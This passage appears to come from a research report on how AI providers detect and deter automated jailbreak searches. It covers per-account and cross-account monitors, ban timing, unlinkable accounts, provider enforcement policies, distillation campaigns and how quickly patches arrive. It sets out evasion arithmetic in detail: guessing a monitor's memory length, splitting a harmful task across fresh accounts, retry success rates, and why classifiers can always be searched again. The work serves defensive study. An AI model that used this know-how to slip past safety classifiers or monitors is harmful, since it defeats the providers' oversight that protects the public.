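Both estimates assume a single account. An attacker with 97 spare accounts could lose one at each detection and finish without waiting. In the $1,500 case, avoiding each detection costs $15 in extra queries, so an attacker who can buy accounts for less than that would do better to let the provider ban them. A longer history raises the attacker's cost only while accounts remain expensive. New accounts don't shorten the wait of about three years estimated for Blacklight, because its history covers all users.

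The number of past queries a defence stores also matters a lot. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) tested Blacklight with a memory of only 50 queries. Once enough unrelated queries separated the attack queries, the attack succeeded almost every time. However, the attacker has to guess how long the memory is, and will be detected if the guess is too low or waste time and money if it is too high.

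Eykholt and colleagues argue that monitoring is useful even if it only slows an attacker down, because that gives the provider time to investigate, tighten its limits or block accounts. They compare it to locking an online account after several wrong passwords, which prevents someone from trying every possibility even though the password is no stronger. They also think that even the few hundred flags raised by the quieter attacks of Debenedetti and colleagues would alert a provider.

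### Why a delayed ban reveals less

A ban also gives the attacker information. In the 2019 design, the provider keeps the similarity encoder secret, so the attacker can't directly check whether two pictures are too similar and learns of a detection only when the provider closes the account. If the account closes immediately after the 51st query, the attacker knows that this query triggered the detector. By repeating the experiment with enough accounts, the attacker could learn which pictures the detector treats as similar.

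Chen and colleagues measured this leak in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. They calculated that an attacker trying to learn as much as possible per query would get about 5.6 bits from each account over about 68 queries. Copying the encoder would probably take thousands of accounts, since it typically requires tens or hundreds of thousands of examples.

The provider can reduce the leak by closing accounts only at fixed points. Suppose it waits until the number of queries from the account reaches the next power of two. An account that the detector flags at query 70 and one that it flags at query 120 would then both close at query 128, and the attacker couldn't tell the two cases apart. If no customer sends more than $2^{20}$ queries (about a million), an account can close at only 21 different points, so each closure reveals at most

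$$\log_2 21 \approx 4.4 \text{ bits}.$$

The delay also gives the attacker extra queries. When the closing points are powers of two, an account may last up to twice as long, so the attacker may need only half as many accounts. Chen and colleagues suggest a finer schedule in which each closing point comes 10% later than the one before. This limits the extra queries to 10%, and their most successful attack would still use about 88 accounts instead of 97. But each closure could then reveal up to 6.7 bits.

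In the example of 660,000 queries, the delay would let each account make 32 queries before closing instead of 20. The attacker would then need about 20,600 accounts instead of 33,000, a reduction of more than a third.

Delaying the ban may be a poor trade-off for a language model. A customer can often tell when the classifier has blocked a query, even without a ban, and the institute's search needed no other information. A delay would not hide that signal. It would be more useful for protecting a background monitor, because the customer learns about its flags only through a ban.

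### When a new account can't be linked to the old one

An attacker who opens an account that the provider can't link to earlier ones starts with a clean record, so a ban costs only the price of a new account. Sun and colleagues (August 2026) calculated how much protection a provider can still get when a harmful task is split among such accounts.

Being stricter with unfamiliar accounts works against a single attempt if honest customers mostly use familiar ones. The provider can pick one piece of work that the harmful task can't do without, and block the first request for it from any unfamiliar account. Suppose this rule would wrongly block a share $d$ of the matching honest requests if it were always on. The provider can lower that share to $\beta$ by applying the rule to only a random fraction $\beta/d$ of attack campaigns. An attacker with one attempt then succeeds with probability

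$$1 - \frac{\beta}{d}.$$

In the most favourable arrangement that Sun and colleagues tested, honest requests for each piece of work always came from the same recognisable group, and the rule stopped every attack while blocking about 0.8% of honest requests. In the least favourable arrangement, every honest user also appeared as a stranger, and stopping every attack meant blocking 17.54% of honest requests. If the provider could block only 1% in that case, the attacker would have a 94% chance of success under the formula. For random arrangements between these extremes, the median success rate at the same limit was about 80%.

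Public chat data doesn't show which accounts belong to the same person, so Sun and colleagues couldn't tell which arrangement is closest to a real service.

Retries remove the advantage even in the favourable case. Suppose a task has $n$ pieces, the provider allows each request with probability $r$, and the attacker can try $R$ times for each piece. If earlier failures don't make later attempts any harder, the chance of getting every piece is

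$$\left[1 - (1-r)^R\right]^n.$$

An attacker who needs four pieces and has a 30% chance of getting each request through succeeds less than 1% of the time with one attempt per piece. This rises to 48% with five attempts, 89% with ten and 99.7% with twenty. The provider would have to block every request for at least one piece, including honest requests, to stop the success rate from climbing towards 100%.

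An attacker learns from an "allow" decision which kind of request gets through, but the provider can't tell from a "block" decision whether it stopped an attacker or a customer. Sun and colleagues calculated that in the most favourable arrangement, where one attempt always failed, the success rate was 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

### The test with 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues began with 500 artificial programming tasks with a harmful purpose, which they ran only in an isolated environment. They kept a task only if two commercial models refused it outright and the attacker's own model, whose refusals had been removed, couldn't complete it alone. The commercial service also had to answer each piece of the task separately, and the combined answers had to work. The main test used the 91 tasks for which they could also produce at least ten matching honest requests for every piece.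 These tasks had 365 pieces in total, with an average of about 31 such requests per piece.

On tasks held back for the final evaluation, the best realistic defence that stayed within the limits on wrongly blocked requests let 97.6% of attacks succeed at the first attempt. A separate check, under conditions that favoured the provider, confirmed that the test could show when a defence worked. A simple filter based on wording cut first-attempt success to 8.75%, and matching requests to a list of known pieces cut it to zero. After a single retry, close to 99% of attacks succeeded against both defences.

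Two idealised defences show that better knowledge of who is behind each account would help the provider much more than better understanding of the text. The first defence was given the exact piece of work each request asked for, but not who would receive the answers. To stop every attack, it had to block 22% of the matching honest requests. The second was told which accounts were pooling their answers, and it stopped every attack without blocking any honest requests.

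These results come from artificial cyber tasks and honest requests that the researchers generated themselves, so the percentages may not apply to real traffic. The argument about retries depends less on these details.

### What carries over to a jailbreak search

The argument about feedback applies well to a jailbreak search, which is a long series of retries. If the provider can't link a new account to a banned one, each replacement starts with no flags. Any defence that counts flags per account then limits the attacker only through the price of new accounts.

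The claim that the provider can't tell an attacker from honest users applies less well to jailbreak search, because honest people rarely send the kind of queries it involves. The provider may be able to recognise each new account as part of an attack after a few queries, even if it never finds out that one person owns them all. A cross-account monitor can also keep a record of failed prompts after the account that sent them is gone, whereas the retry formula holds only if failures leave no such record.

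Identity checks and a price on new accounts would make both kinds of attack more expensive, but the long search much more so. In the example with four pieces and a 30% chance of success for each request, an attacker could expect about nine blocked attempts before completing the task. If every block led to a ban, replacement accounts would cost the attacker around $9 at $1 each, or around $930 at $100 each. The 660,000-query search would cost $33,000 even at $1 per account, because it triggers so many more flags. A price that most honest customers would accept could therefore discourage a long search while hardly affecting a task split into a few requests.

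An identity check could also limit how many accounts one person can open. Suppose someone has 100 verified accounts and the provider bans each one at its tenth flag. That allows 1,000 flags, or about 2,000 queries if the classifier flags half of the queries. The institute's search needed at least 25,000 queries even against a simple classifier, so it would run out of accounts long before it succeeded. But 2,000 queries would still be enough for dozens of PAIR attempts against a model like the GPT-4 of 2023.

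The low starting limits for new customers don't have the same effect, because each account in the example lasts only about 20 queries and the attacker has no use for a higher limit. The provider would need to make accounts harder to open, for instance by requiring a payment or proof of identity.

Sun and colleagues also mention reputation and privacy-preserving credentials, which could let customers prove something about themselves without revealing who they are. They warn that all such measures make access harder for honest users and that attackers will try to evade them. One obvious way is to buy accounts that other people have verified, in which case each ban costs the attacker the price of a verified account. At $5 per account, a search that used up 33,000 accounts would cost $165,000, while a PAIR attacker who lost two would pay $10.

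## What monitoring and enforcement do AI providers carry out?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all say they act against accounts that repeatedly break their rules, usually by giving a warning first and closing the account if the violations continue. In their enforcement documents, they don't state how many flags lead to each step or how many accounts they have closed for jailbreaking. The estimate that a long search could use up 33,000 accounts is based on an assumed ban at the tenth flag, and there is no public figure to use instead. Providers have a good reason to keep the threshold secret, since an attacker who knew it could stop just short of it.

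### From a warning to a closed account

OpenAI gives its business customers the clearest timetable for enforcement. It sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, and an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level gets an error and a warning email. If the high-risk requests continue for a set time, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. The rules name GPT-5, but a code example next to them uses a newer model, so the process probably covers later models too.

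A week could be enough for an automated search, since OpenAI's published rate limits would allow 660,000 queries in less than a day. OpenAI doesn't promise customers the full week, though. It may limit or block an account for suspicious activity, and it can delay a suspected user's answer while it runs more checks. If the request fails them, the user gets no answer. Even if it passes, the delay would slow a search in which each query depends on the last reply.

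OpenAI says it can warn people with their own accounts, suspend their accounts temporarily or close them permanently, and that they can appeal any of these actions. It lists attempts to bypass safety filters as one reason for a warning, and says that circumventing security controls can lead to closure.

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, is the most explicit about repeated jailbreaking. Classifiers rate the severity of harmful prompts and answers. A second system then scores the customer's pattern of use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether it looks intentional. Microsoft gives "recurring jailbreak attempts" as an example of intentional behaviour likely to raise the score. An AI model may review a sample of the flagged material, and an employee may take over if the model's confidence is too low. After confirming abuse, Microsoft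 emails the customer and usually lets them explain or fix the problem before it suspends or ends their access. It may not give them that chance if the abuse is severe or keeps recurring.

Google's *Additional usage policies* describes similar steps for developers using its Gemini models. Automated systems scan their traffic, and staff may review a project that is consistently suspicious. Google may then email the developer, limit their usage, suspend them or, as a last resort, permanently close their access to Gemini and other Google services. For consumer products, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* treats attempts to get round safety protections as misuse, and Google can restrict a person's whole Google account for repeated violations. People who keep their email and photos in that account risk losing much more than access to a chatbot, but this does not deter an attacker who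 opened the account only for the search.

The *Anthropic Usage Policy*, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, allows the company to throttle, suspend or end a violator's access, and to block or change the model's answers. Anthropic bases warnings to business customers on the level of violations across their entire account, so flags from different applications count together. It can also put a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reports that the company has begun asking some users for a government identity document and a live selfie when their activity raises concerns. Anthropic says this applies to a small number of cases.

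The last column of the table lists what the companies' enforcement documents leave out.

| Provider | Documented response to violations | Documented signals | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Warning, throttling, identity check, suspension, ban | Violations across the whole business account; coordinated activity across many accounts | Flags needed for a ban; bans for jailbreaking; whether it looks for jailbreak searches across accounts |
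| OpenAI | Error and warning email, delayed answers, block on one end user, loss of model access, account closure | Repeated high-risk requests from an organisation or one of its users | Risk thresholds; bans for jailbreaking; whether it compares prompts from different customers |
| Google | Email, usage limits, suspension, closure | Classifier flags; consistently suspicious projects; text fragments and usage patterns for one model | Thresholds; bans for jailbreaking; whether it compares fragments from different customers |
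| Microsoft | Automated and human review, email, throttling, suspension, termination | Frequency, severity and apparent intent of harmful use | Scoring formula and thresholds; bans for jailbreaking; whether it compares prompts from different customers |

Companies also report some abuse to the authorities. Anthropic made 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026 to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). In its latest report on the most notable misuse it has stopped, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and other companies "where appropriate". None of the four companies' enforcement documents mentions reporting someone to the authorities merely for trying to jailbreak a model.

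### Comparing one customer with another

Most of these measures work on one customer at a time, so they are weak against an attacker with many accounts. Anthropic is the clearest of the providers about whether it also compares accounts. In its February 2026 statement about efforts to copy its models, Anthropic says it has built tools to detect coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts. It doesn't say whether it also uses them to look for jailbreak searches.

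Google describes a technique that could serve the same purpose. For a version of Gemini 4 Argon labelled "Cyber Permissive", it may turn customers' prompts and the model's answers into "anonymized shingles" and analyse usage patterns. Shingles are normally short, overlapping runs of text, which a computer can compare quickly to find near-copies. Blacklight does much the same with runs of pixel values. Google stores the full logs inside each customer's own environment, so the anonymised fragments may allow it to compare customers, but it doesn't say it does this. Shingles would miss a prompt that an attacker had thoroughly reworded.

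Microsoft's documents describe patterns within a single customer's use. Microsoft also stores prompts for human review separately for each customer. It could still compare prompts across customers elsewhere in the system, but its documents don't suggest that it does.

Google's standard human review doesn't cover customers with a negotiated cloud contract, and Microsoft lets approved customers with sensitive data opt out of its human review. Automated checks may continue for customers who opt out, but Microsoft warns that its detection may be less accurate without human review.

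### Reaching the users of other companies' products

A company that builds a product on another company's model may have only one account with the provider, however many people use the product. Suppose a tutoring app built on an OpenAI model has 10,000 students, and one of them uses it to run a jailbreak search. OpenAI receives all the students' requests from the same organisation. If it continues to flag requests after a warning, OpenAI could cut off the whole organisation, which would also stop the other 9,999 students from using the tutor.

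OpenAI's answer is the safety identifier, a label that tells it which end user made a request without giving the user's name. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* explains how to make one. In the tutoring example it would work like this:

1. The app puts the student's email address or username through a one-way hash, like those in Blacklight, to get a string of characters that doesn't reveal it.
2. The app attaches the string to every request that the student makes.
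3. OpenAI uses the string to trace risky requests to one student.
4. If OpenAI is highly confident that the student has broken its rules, it blocks the string. Later requests with that string return an error, while the other students can carry on.

*Safety*, a section of OpenAI's technical reference, also describes notices that tell the app's developer whether an identifier has been warned or deactivated, so that the developer can investigate. OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an individual identifier, so a mistake would be hard to undo. It also says it currently uses these restrictions for suspicious biological or chemical activity, so they may not affect someone searching for a jailbreak on another subject.

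The identifier is tied to an account on the app, so if the blocked student registers again with a new email address, they get a new identifier with no flags. OpenAI therefore asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. It recommends that apps require users to log in, and notes that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further. The cost of a long search depends largely on the price of replacement accounts, which depends partly on the sign-up rules of every company that resells the model.

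Developers don't have to send identifiers. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* also makes them optional, and says they should be hashed. Anthropic can trace violations more precisely if it receives identifiers, but it also advises businesses to warn, throttle or suspend repeat violators themselves. *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service* (Qiyang, 2024) announced a Microsoft feature that helps customers do this by giving them information about potentially abusive end users.

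A request may pass through more than one company before it reaches the provider. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many providers, warns that requests without an identifier share one account-wide identity. If a provider blocks that identity because of one person, everyone using the account may be affected. Vercel runs a similar service and also lets developers attach safety identifiers.

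Cloud companies differ in how much customer data they share with a model's developer. Google sells access to Claude and GPT models as well as its own. For the most capable of these models, it logs all prompts and answers unless a customer has an approved exemption, and both Google and the model's developer use automated tools to look for abuse. Customers who want Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must agree to share this data with Anthropic. Microsoft doesn't give OpenAI access to the prompts that customers send to OpenAI's models on Azure. If someone searched for a jailbreak on both Azure and OpenAI's own service, neither company would have the whole record, so a cross-account monitor at either one would have fewer related queries to group.

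Stolen credentials also make enforcement harder, because the attacker's requests appear to come from an honest customer. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes criminals who stole AI access keys during break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In such a case, banning the account cuts off the victim, and the attacker loses only a key that took no extra effort to obtain.

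### What the ban counts can show

Anthropic publishes the total number of accounts it bans in each half-year. The earliest figures in the table come from Anthropic (2025), and the latest from its July 2026 update.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
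| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The number of bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and Anthropic gives no reason. It may have gained many more users, found more fraudulent accounts or become stricter. In August 2025 it described the bans as enforcement of its usage policy, but by January 2026 it had added its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. This change in what it counts could explain some earlier differences, but not the large increase, which came later.

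The totals can't show how often Anthropic stops jailbreak searches, because they combine bans made for every reason. Someone who opened an account from an unsupported country counts the same as someone who sent thousands of prohibited prompts. Even a very large search would barely change the total. The 33,000 accounts in the earlier example would be 0.3% of the bans in the first half of 2026.

It would be more useful to know how many flagged queries a typical account sends before Anthropic bans it. That number and the price of a new account would give a fair estimate of what a search costs. The appeal figures don't help with this estimate. They also don't give a false-positive rate, because most people with banned accounts never appeal. The higher share of overturned bans in 2026 could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or became more willing to correct them.

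Well-documented cases of individual accounts being banned for jailbreaking are hard to find. Anthropic says in its September 2026 report that determined attackers continuously test its safeguards, but the report groups cases into seven categories of harm, such as cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance, and jailbreaking is not one of them. The best public evidence of how a provider finds and stops a large group of accounts concerns a different kind of abuse.

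### The campaigns to copy Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models. Training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. The technique is common and legitimate, but Anthropic's terms don't allow competitors to use Claude this way, and the company doesn't sell access to Claude in China. According to Anthropic, the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

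| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | What linked the accounts or identified the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure, with timings that matched the company's public product plans |

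The prompts stood out more as a group than individually. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which would be unremarkable from one customer but became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. A cross-account monitor looks for the same kind of repetition. But the text alone would probably not have been enough to identify who was responsible. For that, Anthropic relied on network addresses, metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same people on their own services.

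The three companies went through resellers, who replaced each account that Anthropic banned. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests to make it harder to detect. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, but of several types, which also made its campaign harder to recognise.

The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. A 660,000-query jailbreak search spread over a thousand accounts would average 660, so the volume per account would not have distinguished the two. The copying accounts probably lasted much longer than the 20 queries in the earlier example because their harmless-looking prompts gave a safety classifier little to flag.

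Anthropic reports the total number of exchanges in each campaign, but doesn't say how many took place before it noticed the campaign or how quickly it closed the accounts. It says it detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic could therefore observe the operation for some time, but it doesn't say whether it was unable to stop the accounts or chose to watch them.

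Late detection does more harm when an attacker is searching for a jailbreak than when a company is copying a model. Stopping the company halfway deprives it of half the data, but an attacker who has already found a universal jailbreak has what they wanted. DeepSeek used less than a quarter of the queries that the UK AI Security Institute needed against Anthropic's classifiers, which suggests that Anthropic can detect campaigns smaller than the institute's search. But DeepSeek used at least five times as many queries as the institute needed against a simple classifier.

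All of these figures come from Anthropic, which also used them to argue for its position on US chip export controls. They are useful evidence about Anthropic's methods, but the account omits the accused companies' side.

Anthropic responded with better classifiers and stricter verification of accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters had often exploited. It also began sharing technical details with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* reports that Anthropic later told US lawmakers about a campaign by Alibaba with nearly 25,000 accounts and more than 28.8 million exchanges. By September it had disclosed campaigns by seven companies, according to a summary in ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The summary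 puts one Alibaba operation at 151 million exchanges and mentions stolen credit cards and illegally obtained access keys, which would mean that the people behind the accounts lose much less money when they are banned.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) then reported that new methods appear to have cut the data copiers collect by 90% to 99%. The same proportional cut to a 660,000-query jailbreak search would leave between 6,600 and 66,000 queries, far fewer than the institute needed against Anthropic's classifiers. But the reported cut is in the data copiers obtained, not the queries they sent, and an attacker searching for a jailbreak can learn even from a blocked query.

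## How long do published jailbreaks keep working?

In 2023 a jailbreak shared online could keep working for months. Providers can now respond faster, and in one test a single example was enough to block nearly all attacks made by the same method. A patch also stops people whom bans would miss, because it blocks the jailbreak on every account, including accounts the provider can't link to each other. But a provider can only patch jailbreaks it knows about, and an attacker who can run a search may find another.

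### Blocking a text, retraining a classifier, changing the model

The quickest patch is to add the known jailbreak to a blocklist and reject any prompt that contains it. Honest customers rarely paste in a known jailbreak, so this should cause few false positives, but changing a few words is enough to avoid a match. A regular expression, a pattern that allows for some variation, catches more rewordings but still matches only the wording of a prompt, not its meaning.

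A provider can instead retrain its safety classifier on examples of the jailbreak. The classifier may then learn what the examples have in common and block variants that nobody has sent yet, including new attacks made by the same method. A different kind of attack may still get through.

The provider can also give the model more safety training or replace it with a new version. A model that gets better at recognising harmful requests may refuse them even when they are disguised in ways its developers never saw, though the same training can affect its answers to harmless questions. Changing the model is the slowest option. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, point out that retraining a leading model takes so much time and money that its safety training is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. A provider can update a separate classifier much more often.

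### Lifetimes in 2023

Shen, Chen and colleagues (*Do Anything Now*, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites. Five of them succeeded about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days, though this doesn't show that it worked for that whole time.

Tests on dated versions of the same model are better evidence. Shen and colleagues tried their prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) combined one very popular jailbreak with 100 sensitive questions. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) compared hand-written jailbreaks with an automated method that creates new prompts for whichever version it attacks.

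| Jailbreaks tested | Model | March 2023 | June 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the main online communities (Shen and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 | 68.5% | 67.1% | 10.3% |
| One popular prompt (Chen, Zaharia and Zou) | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 96% | – |
| The same popular prompt | GPT-4 | 78% | 31% | – |
| Hand-written prompts (*All in How You Ask for It*) | GPT-3.5 | 77.2% | 66.1% | 51.3% |
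| Prompts created anew for each version | GPT-3.5 | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |

The prompts that Shen and colleagues tested lost almost none of their effectiveness in the 104 days between the first two versions, then lost most of it in the next 146. A typical prompt therefore lasted between three and eight months after the March version. The hand-written prompts in the fourth row worked much better against the same November version, probably because the two papers used different prompts and different tests of success. The figures are a rough guide to lifetimes, which depend heavily on the prompt.

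The November patch seems to have blocked the jailbreak prompts themselves rather than the harmful requests inside them. All three versions of GPT-3.5 answered about 41% of the prohibited questions without any jailbreak, so the model hadn't become stricter in general. That figure is high because the questions included topics such as political lobbying and legal advice. But the November version refused many of the jailbreak prompts even when the question inside was what 1 + 1 equals. Light rewording raised the success rate of the best prompt from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. This is what we would expect from a block on known text, although OpenAI didn't say what it had changed.

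GPT-4's June results look more like the effect of a change to the model, since it also answered fewer of the same sensitive questions when Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked them plainly (5%, down from 21% in March). The jailbreak still got about six times as many answers as asking plainly. Updates can also make a model answer more of these questions, as with GPT-3.5, which answered 2% of the plain questions in March and 8% in June.

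The last row of the table is the most relevant to a jailbreak search. It covers a method that started again on each of three versions of GPT-3.5 and worked about equally well on all of them. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) repeated its attacks every two weeks and found something similar. Every attack weakened around an update to GPT-3.5 in mid-February 2024 except PAIR, which also revises its prompts against the current target.

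### Old jailbreaks on newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have followed individual jailbreaks from publication to patch. Most of the recent evidence comes from testing old methods on new models, which shows whether the methods have stopped working but not when.

*JailMeter* (2026) re-tested 11 published methods on eight GPT models and four Llama models. The methods generally succeeded less often on each newer model, most clearly within a family. This fits FAR.AI's leaderboard, where ready-made jailbreaks did badly against the best-defended models. *JailMeter* also found that larger models could be more vulnerable to elaborate jailbreaks, because they are better at following complicated instructions.

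*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reports how long the institute's team needed to break two models. The first took about 10 minutes because an already public attack still worked. The second, released six months later, took more than seven hours. That is a large improvement, but the comparison covers only two models, and the team still broke both.

Newer models aren't always safer. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted an attempt as a jailbreak if at least four of five judges ruled the answer harmful. Attacks built from fixed templates almost never worked on Fable 5 or Opus 4.8, while attacks that adapted to the model's replies did better. Across the two types of attack tried on all three models, 2.72% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5 and 5.76% against Opus 4.8, but 8.19% succeeded against Fable 5.1, the newest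 of the three. A single persuasive request, with no feedback or search, worked 7.63% of the time on Fable 5.1, compared with 0.42% on Fable 5. A full search did less than one percentage point better on Fable 5.1, so an attacker would have gained little from searching.

### Rapid Response: training on one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, asked how well a provider could defend itself after seeing only a few successful jailbreaks. They assumed that the provider can recognise a harmful answer afterwards, even if it was too late to stop it. Their most successful defence then works as follows:

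1. The provider takes one successful example of a jailbreak method.
2. A language model summarises how the example works and writes up to 1,000 similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests.
3. The provider retrains its input classifier on these jailbreaks, together with harmless queries.
4. It adjusts the classifier's threshold to keep the refusal rate the same as before.

The researchers tried this on six jailbreak methods, including PAIR, and three language models, each with a safety classifier that screened its prompts. They prepared two tests for each method. One used new attacks of the same kind on harmful requests the defence had not seen. The other used a modified version of the method, to imitate an attacker who adapts to the patch.

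After one example of each method, retraining cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of the modified versions by a factor of more than 15. If both had worked half the time before the patch, the new attacks would then work about 0.2% of the time and the modified versions about 3%. Refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly.

Most of this protection came from the generated examples. Without them, the average success rate over both tests was about 12%, and with the full 1,000 it was about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the examples also helped, but less consistently.

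Peng and colleagues also tested a defence in which a language model writes regular expressions to match the jailbreaks. After one example, it cut attacks of the same kind more than 15-fold, but it lost much more of its advantage than the retrained classifier when the attacks changed. This is the most direct comparison available between blocking a pattern of text and retraining a classifier, and it favours retraining.

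The modified attacks were prepared in advance, however, and nobody searched for ways past the retrained classifier. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the response works may be able to design attacks around it. They also point out that a patch comes too late if one harmful answer is enough to do serious damage. A patch helps more when an attacker needs a long series of answers, because the provider may be able to block the jailbreak partway through.

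### Retraining every week

Rapid Response measures what happens after one patch. Piet and colleagues studied how well a detector works over ten months as popular jailbreaks change. Their data, from February to December 2023, contains 19,650 harmless queries and about 3,900 jailbreaks. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from the collection by Shen and colleagues, after a careful manual check. The other 3,000 were based on 76 jailbreaks from a website where users voted on which ones worked.

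To simulate which of the 76 jailbreaks people would use on a given day, the researchers assumed two types of user. Novices favour popular jailbreaks, choosing jailbreak $i$ with a probability proportional to $\max(v_i, 0)$, where $v_i$ is its net votes. Experienced users favour jailbreaks that are gaining votes, with a probability proportional to $\max(dv_i/dt, 0)$. The rise and fall of each jailbreak in the data therefore partly reflects these assumptions rather than observed use.

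A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week on its own verdicts. They trained each new version on all the labels that earlier versions had given to new prompts, along with the first month's human labels. Weekly retraining cut the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Having people label every prompt gave the same result.

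This worked because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for last week's detector to recognise most of this week's. It worked less well when the researchers started with only one week of human labels. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, weekly retraining then caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.5% for a detector they never retrained. Retraining every two months was no better than not retraining.

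The assumption fails for new kinds of attack. The retrained detector caught only 14% of successful attacks made with Greedy Coordinate Gradient and 10% of those made with AutoDAN, another automated method, neither of which was in its training data. The detector may also label a missed jailbreak as harmless and then train on that wrong label. The researchers assumed that attackers don't know about the detector, so they didn't test whether an attacker could exploit this.

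For new attacks, Piet and colleagues suggest active monitoring, which tests what a prompt does instead of how it reads. When a model gives a harmful answer, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the request inside it, then tries the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each from a different category of harm. If the answers are harmful in at least five categories, the system flags the jailbreak as universal. This caught 79% of the successful Greedy Coordinate Gradient attacks and 51% of the AutoDAN ones. Its false-positive rate of 1% is too high for automatic blocking, but the researchers think it could alert staff to new methods and supply examples for retraining. Active monitoring could work well with Rapid Response, which needs someone to find the first example.

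### Bounties and the 2025 public test

Providers also pay outsiders to find jailbreaks and report them privately. A good report gives the provider a working example before the jailbreak spreads. Anthropic has a standing programme that rewards people for finding universal jailbreaks against its deployed classifiers. It also gives people one place to report jailbreaks that are already public.

Anthropic's largest published test of this kind ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants had to get Claude, guarded by an early version of Constitutional Classifiers, to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics. The company offered $10,000 to the first person to do this with different jailbreaks and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal one. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people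 took part and had more than 300,000 chats. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

Davies and colleagues put the total effort at about 3,700 hours, or 11 hours per participant. Anthropic paid $55,000, or about $15 per hour of testing, which is cheap. One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is a good result for the classifiers, although a rate based on a single success is very uncertain. Most participants worked by hand for a week. Together they held fewer than half as many chats as the institute's later automated search made queries.

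Lessons from such tests can take much longer to reach the product than a simple patch does. Anthropic reported that its first classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It announced their redesigned successor in January 2026, eleven months after the public test. Cunningham and colleagues report that in more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the new system, no jailbreak got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model's.

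A fix in the summer of 2026 came faster, under unusual pressure. A jailbreak of Anthropic's newest models had led the US government to impose export controls, and by 16 June Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, was describing a shutdown by the White House. Willison (2026) noted on 15 June that Anthropic considered the jailbreak potentially narrow, not universal. On 1 July, Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". The same day, Ticong (2026), in *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*, reported that the government had restored access after a security review.

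At least 16 days passed between public discussion of the jailbreak and the return of the patched model. That is much shorter than jailbreaks lasted in 2023, but it is one case, and few jailbreaks get the attention of the White House. Even with 99% of attempts blocked, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. The patch is much stronger if the provider also acts on failed attempts.

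### When the attacker can search again

Davies and colleagues argue that their search is "not a one-off vulnerability that can be patched". It exploits the line that any classifier has to draw between what it blocks and what it allows. Each response shows the attacker which side of the line a prompt is on. Retraining the classifier moves the line and may well stop the jailbreak that the last search produced, but the attacker can then start searching for the new line.

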